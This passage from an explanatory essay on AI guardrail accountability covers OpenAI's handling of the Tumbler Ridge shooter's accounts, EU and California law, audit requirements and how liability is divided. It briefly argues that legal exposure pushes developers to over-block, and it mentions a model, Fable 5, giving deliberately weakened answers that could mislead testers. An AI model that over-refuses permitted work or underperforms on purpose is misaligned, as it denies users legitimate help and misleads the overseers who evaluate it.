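But OpenAI faced a narrower choice, because people had already read the conversations and found them serious enough for a ban. If one in 500 such accounts belonged to somebody planning to kill, referring them all would produce 499 needless referrals for each correct one. Whether that is too many depends partly on what the police do, since checking existing records harms an innocent person much less than sending officers to their door.

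The ban was also a poor substitute for a referral, because the shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company has promised to improve its detection of returning users, review its automated thresholds periodically and set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

Notifying people can't protect them when a company reports them to the police, because a warning might lead a real attacker to act sooner. Outsiders need to check those decisions instead, for example by comparing the number of referrals with what the police found. OpenAI has agreed to work with Canada on transparency about its reporting.

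Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). When the province sued in September, its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

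In December, a judge refused to seal the conversations wholesale. Days later, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn a patient's intended victim. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support OpenAI's claim that the model resisted her, but they also raise the question of how many refusals to one person should prompt a closer look.

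### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to the five requests. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. If such a service removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking the rules, it must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must cover the facts, any use of automation and the ways to seek redress. Article 20 adds a free complaint system in which software can't make the decision alone, and Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body.

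These rights are hard to apply to chatbots. A service that saves its users' conversations is arguably a hosting service, so a banned user in the EU probably has a right under Article 17 to be told why. A refused question is harder to bring under that article, because the missing answer is not information that the user supplied. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and a private chat is not shared that way.

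OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT's search feature has about 120 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can designate search engines with more than 45 million as very large. Designated search engines must undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, but they don't have to provide the complaint system in Article 20.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, might help a banned user more. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still contest it and ask for human intervention. Refusing one question would rarely have a significant enough effect, but cutting off access to a tool someone needs for work might.

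The EU's AI Act mostly creates duties to regulators and other businesses. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document their models and explain the models' capabilities and limits to businesses that build on them. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article gives a blocked user a right to an explanation or an appeal.

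California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

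From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Like any count of flags, this figure can't show how many people in danger received no referral.

State governments are also suing under broader laws. Eight US attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for different age groups and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

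These cases encourage developers to block more. A company can face very large claims over an answer it should have stopped, while someone it wrongly blocks has often lost only a few hours and very little money. A developer that counts only its own legal costs in the cost rule will therefore set the threshold too low and block too much.

### What an outside auditor would need

Regulators and courts can judge a guardrail properly only if somebody outside the company has examined it. Developers grant much of the access for testing voluntarily. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test either company's new models. The institute later tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so access had not ended, but it still depended on the developer's agreement.

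Sending prompts to the finished product is not enough. Someone who tested Fable 5's knowledge of AI development on launch day could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's real ability. An auditor would need:

- every version of the written policy, with dates
- a full list of interventions, including any that users can't see
- thresholds and scores, so that the auditor can calculate what other settings would do
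- random samples of flagged and unflagged messages, as well as cases near the threshold
- error rates by language and by the group a message mentions
- records of appeals, referrals and bans, with the outcomes and the time each took
- test accounts that the system treats like any others

An auditor who used only appeal records would misjudge how many blocks were mistakes. Suppose a service makes 10,000 blocks, 100 users appeal, and reviewers overturn 60 of those blocks. Applying the 60% rate to all the blocks would suggest 6,000 mistakes. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If the auditor sampled the other 9,900 blocks and found that 15% were wrong, the estimated total would be about 1,500 mistakes. The appeal rate could also underestimate mistakes if most wrongly blocked users gave up.

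Auditors have to protect privacy too, since they would be reading users' conversations. They could work on redacted messages inside the company's systems and export only totals. Redaction may remove the context needed to judge a difficult case, so a few approved auditors would probably need to see some unredacted messages.

### Dividing responsibility

An audit can also show who made the mistake. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on one company's model and screens it with another company's guard model. The most reasonable starting point is to hold each company responsible for what it controls.

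| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The model gave dangerous instructions that its training should have stopped | Model developer |
| The guard misjudged a plainly harmless message | Guardrail supplier, and the bank if it never tested the guard on its own traffic |
| An update changed the guard's verdicts without warning | Guardrail supplier |
| The policy banned a question that customers need to ask | The bank, if it wrote the policy |
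| The threshold was too low | Whoever set it |
| A blocked customer got no explanation, fallback or way to complain | The bank |

Contracts may divide the costs differently. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted biology access, the customer must cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can also suspend that access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Making the customer pay for claims is fair enough if a laboratory ignored an employee's misuse, but harder to defend if OpenAI's own monitoring should have caught the same activity. The clause settles only what OpenAI and the customer owe each other, so it doesn't by itself stop an injured person from suing OpenAI.

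The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* barred members from extending their access to customers. Anthropic allows security firms to offer some services of this kind, but approves each one separately. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only work the staff have reviewed. The firm must name a security contact and the company officer who signs off, so a client can find out who is responsible.

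A business that downloads a free guard model has no comparable supplier to turn to. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, disclaims all warranties. The business then has to test the guard, set the threshold and correct mistakes itself.

In the bank's case, customers may not know that the other two companies exist, so the bank should take the complaint first. It needs each supplier to record which rule a message triggered, which version of the guard made the decision and what score it gave. Without those records, the bank can't explain the block to the customer or stop it from happening again.
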